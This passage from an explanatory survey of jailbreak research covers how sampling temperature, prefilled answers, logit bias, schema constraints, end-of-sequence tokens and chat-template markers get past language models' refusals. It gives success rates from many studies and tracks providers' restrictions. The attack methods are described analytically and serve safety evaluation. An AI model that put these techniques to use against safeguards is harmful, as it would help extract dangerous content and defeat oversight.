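| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The rate rises with temperature in all seven models, and newer or larger models are not consistently more stable. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly worse at a temperature of 2 than the much older Qwen2.5-7B. At that temperature, a single answer was still a refusal 91.9% of the time on average, so here too the larger numbers come from combining temperature with repetition.

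These are not attack success rates, because some of the refused requests were harmless and a coherent answer that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous. Howard and colleagues also turned reasoning off in the models that offer it and stopped each answer at 128 tokens. High temperatures did not make the models generally harmful. Among requests that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the answers at temperature 2 were harmful.

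The temperature can only be raised so far before answers become incoherent. With Llama 3.1's default top-p of 0.9 and no other limit, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of answers as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all at 2. Howard and colleagues had to switch that model to p-less sampling, a newer method whose cut-off adapts to how spread out the probabilities are. The other models kept their default limits, which include a top-k of 20 or 64. These limits exclude most unlikely tokens, which also keeps the text readable when a model fails to refuse.

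### Which settings users can still change

People who run an open-weight model themselves often sample at random without choosing to. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has a default temperature of 0.8 (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). An ordinary user who repeats a question therefore gets a new random sample each time.

For Claude, the restrictions on these settings came in stages:

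- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists a temperature range from 0 to 1 for Claude in AWS's *Request and Response*, with 1 as the default. This is half the range of OpenAI's interface.
- In 2025 the default top-p for all Claude models went from 0.999 to 0.99. Anthropic's *Release Notes* give better answers and fewer tool errors as the reason, and do not mention safety. With extended thinking on, customers could choose only values from 0.95 to 1.
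- Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic.
- Claude Sonnet 5 ignores all three settings without returning the error that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 give, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

OpenAI's sampling limits on its reasoning models also predate the GPT-6 family. According to an error message a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the model supports only the default temperature of 1.

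Capping the temperature at 1 would have done little against the exploit that Qi and colleagues reran, because it never used a higher temperature. If customers can't change any of the settings, they can't search for a combination that gets past a refusal, but they can still repeat the request. In tests by Howard and colleagues, sampling ten responses at a temperature of 1 got past between 3% and 17% of refusals. Those tests used small open models with no outside filter, so the rates for a large commercial service could be very different.

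The restriction can mislead researchers when it is applied silently. A tester who varies the temperature of Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter will get answers at every value, but all of them will be sampled with the same settings. The model's refusals will therefore seem not to depend on temperature, whether or not they do.

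## Fixing or constraining the first words of the answer

Prefilling sets the opening of the answer directly, whereas changing the sampling settings only makes an unlikely opening more likely. People use prefilling to get past refusals, but Anthropic was still recommending it to customers for ordinary purposes in 2025.

### Continuing an answer that has already begun

A prefill fixes the first few tokens of the answer, where the model would normally have started to refuse. It leaves the request and the model's parameters unchanged.

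*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as continuing from a prefill as if it had written it, because the sequence doesn't record who wrote each token. According to *INSEP* (2026), the model "appears to have already agreed" to the request. This explanation doesn't assume anything about what the model believes, since in ordinary text an answer that begins by agreeing usually goes on to help.

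*J-Anchor* (2026) distinguishes a short prefill, such as a phrase of agreement, from a "deep prefill" of several sentences or part of an answer. After a short prefill, a model can still refuse before writing anything harmful, but after a deep one it may have to stop partway through harmful content.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of length on Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2024, using the opening tokens of harmful answers to their 330 instructions.

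| Tokens fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without a prefill, the attack success rate was close to zero. Prefilling five harmful tokens raised it about three quarters as much as prefilling 40 did, and the rate then levelled off. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of attempts failed, so the model did not always continue the harmful text it was given. These figures are now mostly a historical baseline.

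### A test of 50 open-weight models

In February 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reported a much broader test of 50 models from six developers. The models covered were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. They ranged from small models to some of the largest open ones, including Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. The 179 requests came from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

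The researchers compared 23 kinds of prefill. Some were statements agreeing to help, others imitated a type of document, and a few were deliberately scrambled text. Each kind had five variants per request, making 115 prefills per request, none of them adapted to a particular model. A version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed wrote the variants for most kinds, and short programs produced the rest.

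An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had to give it at least 4 out of 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and Qwen3Guard had to label it harmful. Neither judge saw the prefill, so any harmful words in it could not count as the tested model's own.

This is a strict standard for a single answer, but the attack had many tries. Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The first is for the best single kind of prefill, where one success among its five variants is enough. The second is for all 23 kinds together, where one success in 115 tries is enough. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. Through repetition alone, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

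For six large recent models, the results with prefilling were:

- The best single kind succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next.
- With all 23 kinds available, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model.
- The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which reasons before it answers, was the most resistant. The best single kind succeeded on about 32% of requests, and all kinds together on 75%.

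The GPT-OSS figures come from a setting in which the model skipped its reasoning, and the model did much better when it could reason.

A model that refuses well in normal use may still be weak against prefilling. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, but the best single prefill succeeded on over 90% of requests for two of these models. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models already failed often when the researchers just repeated the request, so prefilling had less room to raise their failure rate.

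A later paper, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), reuses the 23 kinds of prefill but accounts for this by subtracting the rate at which a model complies without a prefill from the rate with one. DeepSeek-R1 complies 83% of the time without a prefill, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points.

Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families the combined rate for all kinds was about the same at every size, and in one Qwen3 series of reasoning models the larger versions did worse. Struppek and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on training than on parameter count. The large gap between the two versions of Qwen3-Next supports this.

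### Why some openings work better than others

The best-known kind of prefill, a general phrase of agreement, was one of the weakest. These are average success rates over the six large models for some of the kinds:

| Kind of prefill | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of internal system messages | 73.7% |
| Invented scholarly references on the topic | 67.5% |
| Start of a sequence for the model to complete | 67.3% |
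| Agreement that names the topic of the request | 47.1% |
| General agreement | 19.6% |

A prefill that agreed to the request succeeded more than twice as often when it named the topic. Prefills that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it, also did poorly.

Results vary just as widely in other tests. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), a short affirmative opening succeeded only 6.74% of the time on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with no added defence. Bach and colleagues had a 96% success rate using harmful openings on Qwen-3-8B. The two tests differ in more than the prefill, so the gap has several possible causes, but a low success rate for one short phrase is weak evidence that other openings would also fail.

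Newer models often return to a refusal after a prefill that contains only an agreement, which complicates the idea of shallow alignment. If a refusal depended only on the first few tokens, almost any agreement would remove it, so these models' safety training must have some effect beyond the first words. They return to a refusal less often when the prefill also contains material on the topic, which fits Lyu and colleagues' argument that models tend to continue whatever the most recent text has started.

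It also affects how developers should test a defence, since a model could learn to resist only one familiar phrase. *INSEP* trains its models on 86 different openings and tests them on others not in the training set.

### Where a reasoning model's answer begins

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its final answer, so a prefill can go at the start of either. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning. In the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal.

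The researchers counted an attack as successful even when the model wrote harmful text in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. The harmful text was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or computer code. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, but a service that hid the reasoning would show users only the refusal, so the reported success rates may overstate the risk for such a service.

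GPT-OSS resisted prefills placed in its reasoning much better. The 23 kinds of prefill together succeeded on 25% of requests for the 120-billion-parameter version, which usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99% for both sizes of the model. Most of its resistance therefore depended on reasoning first.

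Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, but almost every kind of prefill lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. Struppek and colleagues point out that this may not matter much to an attacker, because many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning. The newest Qwen models mostly kept reasoning despite prefills meant to prevent it.

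The researchers then tailored prefills to particular models, based on how each model usually reasons about borderline requests. For GPT-OSS-120B, one tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests and produced longer answers than the general prefills did. The model's MATH-500 score with this prefill was only 4.8 points below normal. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short as well raised it to 83.8%. Reasoning gives a model another chance to refuse, but someone who can write part of that reasoning can also influence its conclusion.

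This problem also affects models accessed through an API. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) assumes an attacker with only ordinary API access. If an interface accepts text in the model's role, the attacker can write the start of the answer. Some interfaces also accept text presented as the model's earlier reasoning.

#### How useful the harmful answers were

Prefilling can have a high success rate and still produce worse answers than an unrestricted model would give. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled answers with those from "abliterated" models, whose parameters have been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 chose the clearer and more complete answer in each pair. It chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated model's answer in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling therefore often got less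 detailed answers from the two Qwen models.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The prompts called for fairly general information, so the rates may not apply to harder technical requests.

### Showing the model how to turn back

A prefill takes up the start of the answer, where a refusal usually goes, so one possible defence is to show the model how to refuse later in the answer. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, put example exchanges before the harmful request. In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from such examples without further training.

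The experiments tested two types of example on nine open models, with six tokens of each answer fixed. In the first type, the assistant refuses a harmful request immediately. In the second, which is drawn from a pool of varied responses, it starts to agree, then turns back with a word such as "however" and refuses. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models, with a fine-tuned model as the judge.

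| Model and test set | No examples | Immediate refusals | Agreement, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, AdvBench | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SorryBench | 42.0% | 51.6% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, SorryBench | 68.2% | 67.3% | 62.9% |

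Examples of immediate refusal helped little on most models, presumably because they show only how to begin an answer, and the prefill has already begun it. Examples that start to comply and then refuse worked much better on AdvBench, except with Mistral. On SorryBench they made little difference to either model in the table. Xue and colleagues say the method is often sensitive to how closely the examples resemble the request, which may partly explain this.

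The defence also weakened when the request itself contained a jailbreak. With examples that turn back, prefilling alone succeeded on 10% of another set of requests to Vicuna-7B. Adding any of three older jailbreaks raised the success rate to between 72% and 78%.

The main drawback was over-refusal, because the same examples made most of the models refuse many harmless requests. Larger models were no better. The examples show an assistant that starts to help and then declines, and a model can apply that pattern to any request. Someone who runs an open-weight model could also delete them, so the examples could help only on a service where the company controls the prompt but customers can still prefill the answer.

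The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench without examples, it was 73.1% under a rule that looked for refusal phrases and 22.9% under the judge model. Many answers without a standard refusal were apparently not harmful either.

### Changing the scores or restricting the format

Two methods related to prefilling influence an answer without supplying its opening text. One changes the scores from which the software picks each token, and the other allows only answers in a certain format.

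At a temperature of 1, adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ. In the earlier invented example, where the main refusal had a probability of 95%, a bias of 5 would raise the compliant opening from 1.5% to about 69%. If the software banned the main refusal instead, the second refusal would rise from 3% to 60% and the compliant opening only to 30%. Banning one refusal phrase may therefore just make the model refuse with another.

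Like prefilling, biasing a token changes how the answer opens without changing the model's parameters. But the opening still depends partly on chance, and a fixed bias applies throughout the answer, so it can also distort later text.

A person can also change the scores through the prompt, without access to the decoding software. In an attack called GCG, a program searches for a string that makes an affirmative opening more likely when added to a harmful request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 36.5% for GCG, compared with 42.1% for prefilling five tokens. Finding the string takes much more work than writing a prefill, but a user can send it as ordinary message text even where the interface does not accept a prefill.

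Constrained output restricts the whole answer. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a developer can supply a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and the response must conform to it. Software usually enforces the schema by removing every token that would break the format and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, much as top-k sampling does. But unlike top-k, which removes the least probable tokens, a schema can remove the most probable one. If a hypothetical format excluded both refusals in the example above, the probability of the compliant opening would rise from 1.5% to 75%.

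A schema resembles a prefill when it prevents the answer from starting with a refusal. Unlike a prefill, it can restrict the whole answer, but the model still chooses the content within the permitted format. If the format includes a free-text field, the model can refuse there.

When Ma and colleagues forced their models' one-word decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe. This tested a defence, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, but it suggests that fixing a field early in an answer can affect safety as strongly as fixing the opening.

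### Providers and prefilled answers

Anthropic has changed its policy on prefilling a good deal. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "powerful technique" and recommended it for setting the output format, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. By October 2025, Anthropic did not allow prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering.

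According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, return an error if the last message in a request is a partly written answer (a prefill). Anthropic says the models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer need a prefill. It does not give safety as a reason, although Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that attackers could exploit the feature.

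Older models still accept prefills. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists retirement dates of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, but none for Claude Haiku 4.5. Customers of the newer models can still add invented assistant messages earlier in a conversation, which is a separate technique from prefilling.

There is also an exception for retries. If a Claude model refuses partway through an answer, the customer may be able to send the unfinished text to a substitute model, which continues it. The customer needs a code from the refused request, and the text has to match what the first model wrote. A mismatch causes an error by default, so customers cannot freely choose the opening.

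Some companies have blocked prefilling through their APIs, but several providers still supported it when Struppek and colleagues published their study. Blocking it in an API has no effect on open-weight models.

Removing the feature affects ordinary customers too. Anthropic suggests these replacements:

| Former use of prefilling | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing a data format or choosing from a list of labels | Schema-constrained output or a tool with the permitted labels |
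| Skipping introductory text | An instruction to answer directly, with any remaining introduction removed afterwards |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearly worded request |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A new user message that quotes where the answer stopped |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | The same reminders in a user message |

Most of these replacements are requests for something that a prefill guaranteed. For instance, if an answer breaks off mid-sentence, a prefill lets the model continue from the next token, while a new message starts a new answer that may repeat or rephrase the end of the old one. Schemas do provide a guarantee, but only for the format.

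The third use is the hardest to separate from an attack, since a prefill that gets past a mistaken refusal will get past a justified one in the same way. Anthropic says Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should. If so, honest customers lose little, but they have one less way around any remaining mistaken refusals.

Anthropic no longer lets customers force Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1 to use a tool, which had been another way to determine how a response begins. Both models still support schema-constrained output.

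These restrictions also prevent outside researchers without special access from repeating the prefilling tests on the newest Claude models. As a result, they can't tell whether those models would recover from a harmful opening or are safer only because customers can no longer supply one.

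## End-of-sequence tokens added to the prompt

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inconspicuous*, found that several safety-trained models refuse harmful questions less often when a few end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens follow the question. The wording of the request stays the same. Shallow safety alignment doesn't fully explain the effect, because the model still chooses the first word of its answer, and the changed prompt makes it less likely to begin with a refusal.

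The study first came out in 2024 under a different title, with tests on 12 open models. The August 2025 version, published at the computer security conference USENIX Security, covers 16 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and eight jailbreak techniques. It reaches the same general conclusion. The results for individual models, given in the 2024 version, vary widely.

### Results on twelve models

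The researchers asked each model 128 harmful questions from AdvBench, using the model's official system prompt and greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). They asked each question unchanged, then with one EOS token after it, then with two, and so on up to 19. The attack on a question counted as a success if any of the 19 altered prompts got a harmful answer.

An answer counted as harmful only if it contained none of about 30 phrases typical of refusals and GPT-3.5 Turbo then classified it as giving harmful content on the topic of the question.

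| Model | Question alone | With 1 to 19 EOS tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 0% | 71.09% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.78% | 68.75% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 0% | 32.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.53% | 28.12% |
| MPT-7B | 5.47% | 15.63% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.56% | 12.50% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0% | 10.94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9.38% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.91% | 7.81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 5.47% |
| Vicuna-1.3-7B | 3.12% | 5.47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0.78% |

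The rate rose on every model, but on nine of the twelve it rose by less than 11 percentage points. On Llama-2-13B, the increase was one question out of 128. Two versions of Vicuna with the same number of parameters had final rates of 71% and 5%. The weakness therefore seems to depend on how developers trained each model, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Nineteen chances per question

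The unchanged question had one chance to draw a harmful answer, and the altered question had 19. If each altered prompt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.06)¹⁹ ≈ 69%

which is about what Tulu-2-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B scored. On the same assumption, a chance of 0.3% per prompt would produce the result for Llama-3-8B.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this problem, because the 19 prompts differ in their number of EOS tokens and the model may answer each one differently. In one test on Qwen1.5-7B, a prompt succeeded with five EOS tokens and failed with six.

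The 19 prompts are so similar that their results are probably not independent, so the average success rate per prompt could be well above 6%. Without assuming independence, the reported figure for Vicuna-1.5-7B is consistent with any average between 3.7% and 71%. The average would be 3.7% if each of the 91 successful questions succeeded with only one number of tokens, and 71% if each succeeded with all 19.

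Another experiment in the study gives a rough idea of where Tulu-2-7B falls in this range. The researchers added exactly ten EOS tokens to prompts for GCG, the automated search for strings that weaken refusals. The success rate was above 10% before the search had changed anything. These prompts also contained the filler text from which GCG starts, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that adding a fixed number of tokens raises this model's success rate, but to a level far below 68.75%.

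The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 19 tries. When the researchers labelled 200 answers from other attacks by hand, they found that the two checks combined had mislabelled 6.15% of the safe answers as harmful. If such errors were independent, they would produce a measured success rate of about 70% over 19 tries even if every answer were harmless. Errors can't have been that common on Llama-2-13B, which had the same 19 chances and scored 0.78%. But stock refusals are easy to recognise, and a model that gives odd answers to odd prompts would be harder to judge.

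The validation figures are also inconsistent. The combined check reportedly caught 88.46% of the harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo alone caught 78.46%. Requiring a second check to agree can't increase the number of answers caught, so either one of the figures is wrong or the model gave different verdicts when asked again.

To separate the effect of the token from the effect of repeated attempts, a tester could try another small change 19 times, such as adding 1 to 19 commas to the same questions, and use the same judge. If commas succeeded on 65% of Vicuna-1.5-7B's questions, the EOS token would have little to do with the result, whereas a 5% success rate would suggest that the token matters a great deal. A tester could also choose the best number of EOS tokens on half of the questions and report its success rate on the other half. Sampling the unchanged question 19 times at a higher temperature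 would show how often repetition alone succeeds.

### Tests with equal numbers of tries

Yu and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons by combining EOS tokens with existing attacks. They fixed the number of tokens at ten and gave each attack the same budget with and without them.

GCG had up to 500 search steps per question, and its results are averages of three runs. The tokens raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both Llama 2 models. The other attack, GPTFuzzer, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a set of jailbreak prompts, with up to 100 tries per question. The tokens raised its success rate by more than 20 points on Llama-2-7B and about 30 on Gemma-7B. Both attacks gained little on models where they already succeeded nearly every time.

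These results are better evidence than the direct test because repeated attempts help equally with and without the EOS tokens. However, they may show only that the tokens make it easier to find a prompt that works, since both attacks search with the tokens already in place. This could explain why Llama-2-13B almost completely resisted the tokens on their own but became much more vulnerable to GCG when they were added.

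EOS tokens did less well when combined with two simpler methods. One adds a phrase of agreement after the question, and the other puts one to three examples of harmful compliance before it. The researchers again tried every number of EOS tokens from 1 to 19. On Vicuna-1.5-7B, EOS tokens alone had succeeded on 71% of questions. They succeeded on 67% with the phrase of agreement and on no more than 8% with the examples. It is odd that examples of compliance weakened the attack so much. The researchers suggest that a longer prompt may need more EOS tokens. Alternatively, the effect may depend on details of the prompt that have little to do with harm.

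#### Does it have to be the EOS token?

Ten extra tokens of any kind might help an attack, so the researchers also compared different tokens. They repeated the GPTFuzzer test on Gemma-2B with ten candidates:

- four special tokens, namely EOS, the token that marks the beginning of a text, the padding token that fills unused positions, and the token that stands for unknown text;
- four common tokens, namely the comma, the full stop, "the" and "that";
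- two rare tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data.

The EOS token raised the success rate most, and the beginning-of-text and unknown tokens raised it somewhat. The padding token, the common tokens and the rare tokens reduced it.

This comparison is the right kind of control because every token had the same number of tries. It is evidence against the idea that any extra token would work, at least for Gemma-2B, and it also shows that being rare isn't enough to make a token work. But Gemma-2B was only moderately sensitive to EOS tokens in the direct test, and the comparison doesn't cover Vicuna-1.5-7B or Tulu-2-7B, whose results most need explaining. We also can't tell from it how well commas would have worked without GPTFuzzer.

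### The boundary explanation

Each layer of a language model turns every token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation. The researchers compared these representations for harmful and harmless questions. They used a set of 256 questions in which ChatGPT had made harmless versions of the harmful ones with as few changes as possible, for instance by asking how to prevent an offence instead of how to commit it.

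Harmful and harmless questions were mixed together in the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B but formed separate groups in later layers. Yu and colleagues call the division between these groups a refusal boundary, and report that EOS tokens move both kinds of question towards it. A harmful question that crosses the boundary should then get an answer. They call the effect "context segmentation", which fits the usual use of EOS tokens to separate texts.

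They also describe the idea mathematically, by treating the model's answer as an average over hidden concepts that the model might associate with the prompt. With only two concepts, harmful and harmless, the chance of refusing a prompt x is

P(refusal | x) = P(refusal | x, harmful) × P(harmful | x) + P(refusal | x, harmless) × P(harmless | x)

Suppose a model refuses 99% of the time when it treats a question as harmful and 2% of the time when it treats it as harmless. If the probability that it treats a question as harmful is 98%, it refuses 97% of the time. If added tokens lower that probability to 50%, it refuses about half the time, even though it still refuses 99% of the time when it treats the question as harmful. The formula behind these numbers holds for any way of dividing up the possibilities, so it makes the explanation precise but isn't evidence for it.

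The second part of the explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The weights sum to one, so the more attention a token draws, the less is left for the question. In Llama-2-7B, EOS tokens drew much less attention than the strings GCG finds. According to the researchers, this is why the model still answers the question instead of going off topic.

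But GCG picks its strings for their influence on the model, so almost any filler might draw less attention. A comparison with commas would be more informative. It also isn't obvious how tokens that receive little attention can move the representation so far. Part of the answer may be where the representation is measured. If that is the last position in the prompt, adding EOS tokens changes which token is there, and the researchers say that an EOS token's representation lies near the boundary.

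#### What the plots can establish

To compare layers, the researchers used t-SNE to plot Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional representations in two dimensions. This method places points near each other if they are close neighbours in the original space. Such a plot can show that a model represents two sets of questions differently. However, it can't show how far a question is from a boundary, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between groups, and a line drawn between two groups in the plot may not match any surface in the original space.

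Other ways of plotting the data preserve more of the geometry but still discard most of the dimensions. Adding ten EOS tokens also changes the prompt's length and format, and either change could shift its position on the plot. Even a real shift towards the harmless group might accompany the loss of refusals without causing it. Testing whether the shift is the cause requires changing the representation directly and seeing whether refusals change, as research on refusal directions does.

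The boundary explanation can be tested without a plot. If EOS tokens also move harmless questions towards the boundary, the model should refuse more of them. The researchers explain that six tokens can fail where five succeeded because the extra token pushes the question back to the harmful side. This is harder to test because, without a measured distance, it could explain any pattern of successes and failures.

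Later work supports the general idea of a boundary. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared seven jailbreak methods on a large scale and found that these methods move harmful requests outside a "safety boundary". They also concluded that earlier explanations of jailbreaks disagreed because the studies examined too few examples, which is a reason for caution about plots of a few hundred questions on two models.

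### Other small changes that have the same effect

The models that failed most often with EOS tokens may be sensitive to many unusual inputs, not just those tokens. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found by accident that one space after the marker for the assistant's turn could make models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. They tested 100 AdvBench requests without searching over the number of spaces. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% on Mistral-7B. The rate stayed at 0% on Llama-2-7B and rose only to 3% on Llama-3-8B.

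Vicuna is therefore vulnerable to both changes, while the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models resist them fairly well. The two changes are only loosely comparable, because the space comes right where the answer starts and so is more like a very short prefill. The judge was also only a list of refusal phrases, although its labels matched the researchers' on 74 of the 80 answers they checked.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' pretraining text. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space is rarely its own token. When the researchers tokenized 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was a number more than 95% of the time for most of the tokenizers. Vicuna never began an answer with a number when the prompt was normal, but it did so 82% of the time with the added space, often to start a numbered list.

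The EOS token may work in a similar way. In training data it usually comes before something new, such as an unrelated document or another turn in a conversation, so after several of them a model may be less likely to write the usual reply. This explanation depends on what the model has learned about the EOS token specifically, which would fit the failure of the rare tokens on Gemma-2B. It doesn't require a boundary between harmful and harmless questions.

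A related explanation is that safety training contains too few unusual prompts. Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied spelling changes that leave a request readable but split its important words into unfamiliar pieces. None of the three public safety datasets they examined contained prompts deliberately altered this way. On five small models, including Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, an automated search found spelling changes that removed the refusal's usual first token for 80% to 100% of the requests the models had refused. The study didn't test EOS tokens, and a different first token doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. But the results suggest that small models newer than those in the 2024 study still learn to refuse requests mainly in their usual form.

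### Whether the token reaches the model

The attack depends on the model receiving a real EOS token, and only someone who runs an open-weight model can be sure that it does. If a commercial service deletes the token or treats its name as ordinary text, the attack adds at most a few meaningless characters to the end of a question.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues described this as a major limitation and cited a report that OpenAI filtered its end-of-text token out of messages on the ChatGPT website. In the published version of the paper, they developed a way to probe commercial APIs and concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen service do not filter EOS tokens, "making them similarly vulnerable". Both findings can be true, since a company may filter the tokens on its website but not in its API.

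The attack works only if the EOS token reaches the model, but that doesn't guarantee success. In the direct test, Llama-2-13B received every EOS token and gave a harmful answer to only one question.

Other security researchers also sent special tokens through ordinary input fields and disrupted both self-hosted and managed services, according to the abstract of their Black Hat Europe talk, reposted on the blog cysecstream (2026). The tokens crashed some services and interrupted or contaminated conversations on others. The talk was about reliability and did not measure refusals. Its slides, Black Hat's *Token Injection* (2025), list different boundary tokens for OpenAI's and Meta's models, so an attacker also has to know which token the model uses.

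A company could block the EOS token and still leave other special tokens available. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of special tokens to get past refusals on online services, and found that removing these tokens from the input helps less than one might expect.

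## Role and turn markers placed inside a message

The markers in a chat template show who wrote each message. Models treat the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them, so removing, inserting or imitating these markers can change a model's answer.

### Why a model needs to know who is speaking

A base model given "What is 1+1?" may continue with another question instead of an answer. People first avoided this by typing labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). Developers later replaced the labels with markers that the software inserts.

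The markers now also indicate authority. Developers train models to prioritize system instructions over a user's, and to treat tool output, such as a web page, as information rather than instructions. This matters most for agents, models that call tools and act on the results. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries it out.

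A model can reliably identify the speaker by finding the most recent special token that starts a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, needs only two layers to do this. But a model could also go by writing style, or by anything that looks like a marker. In ordinary training conversations these methods give the same answer, so training doesn't necessarily teach the reliable one.

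Things can go wrong in three ways:

- Someone who controls the prompt format changes the chat template or leaves it out.
- The software converts marker names typed in a message into real special tokens.
- A message contains ordinary text that imitates the markers or the style of another speaker.

### Changing or leaving out the template

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, started from the observation that models learn to follow a template that users don't have to follow. It tested two manipulations. A "format mismatch" changes or removes the template. A "message overflow" extends the user's text into the place where the model's answer should begin, which has the same effect as prefilling.

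The researchers sent eight models the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled harmful. ChatML is OpenAI's template, and the last column gives results for a message overflow with a short phrase of agreement.

| Model | Normal template | No template | ChatML instead | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
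| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | not tested | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | not possible | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | not possible | not possible | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | not possible | not possible | 24.2% |

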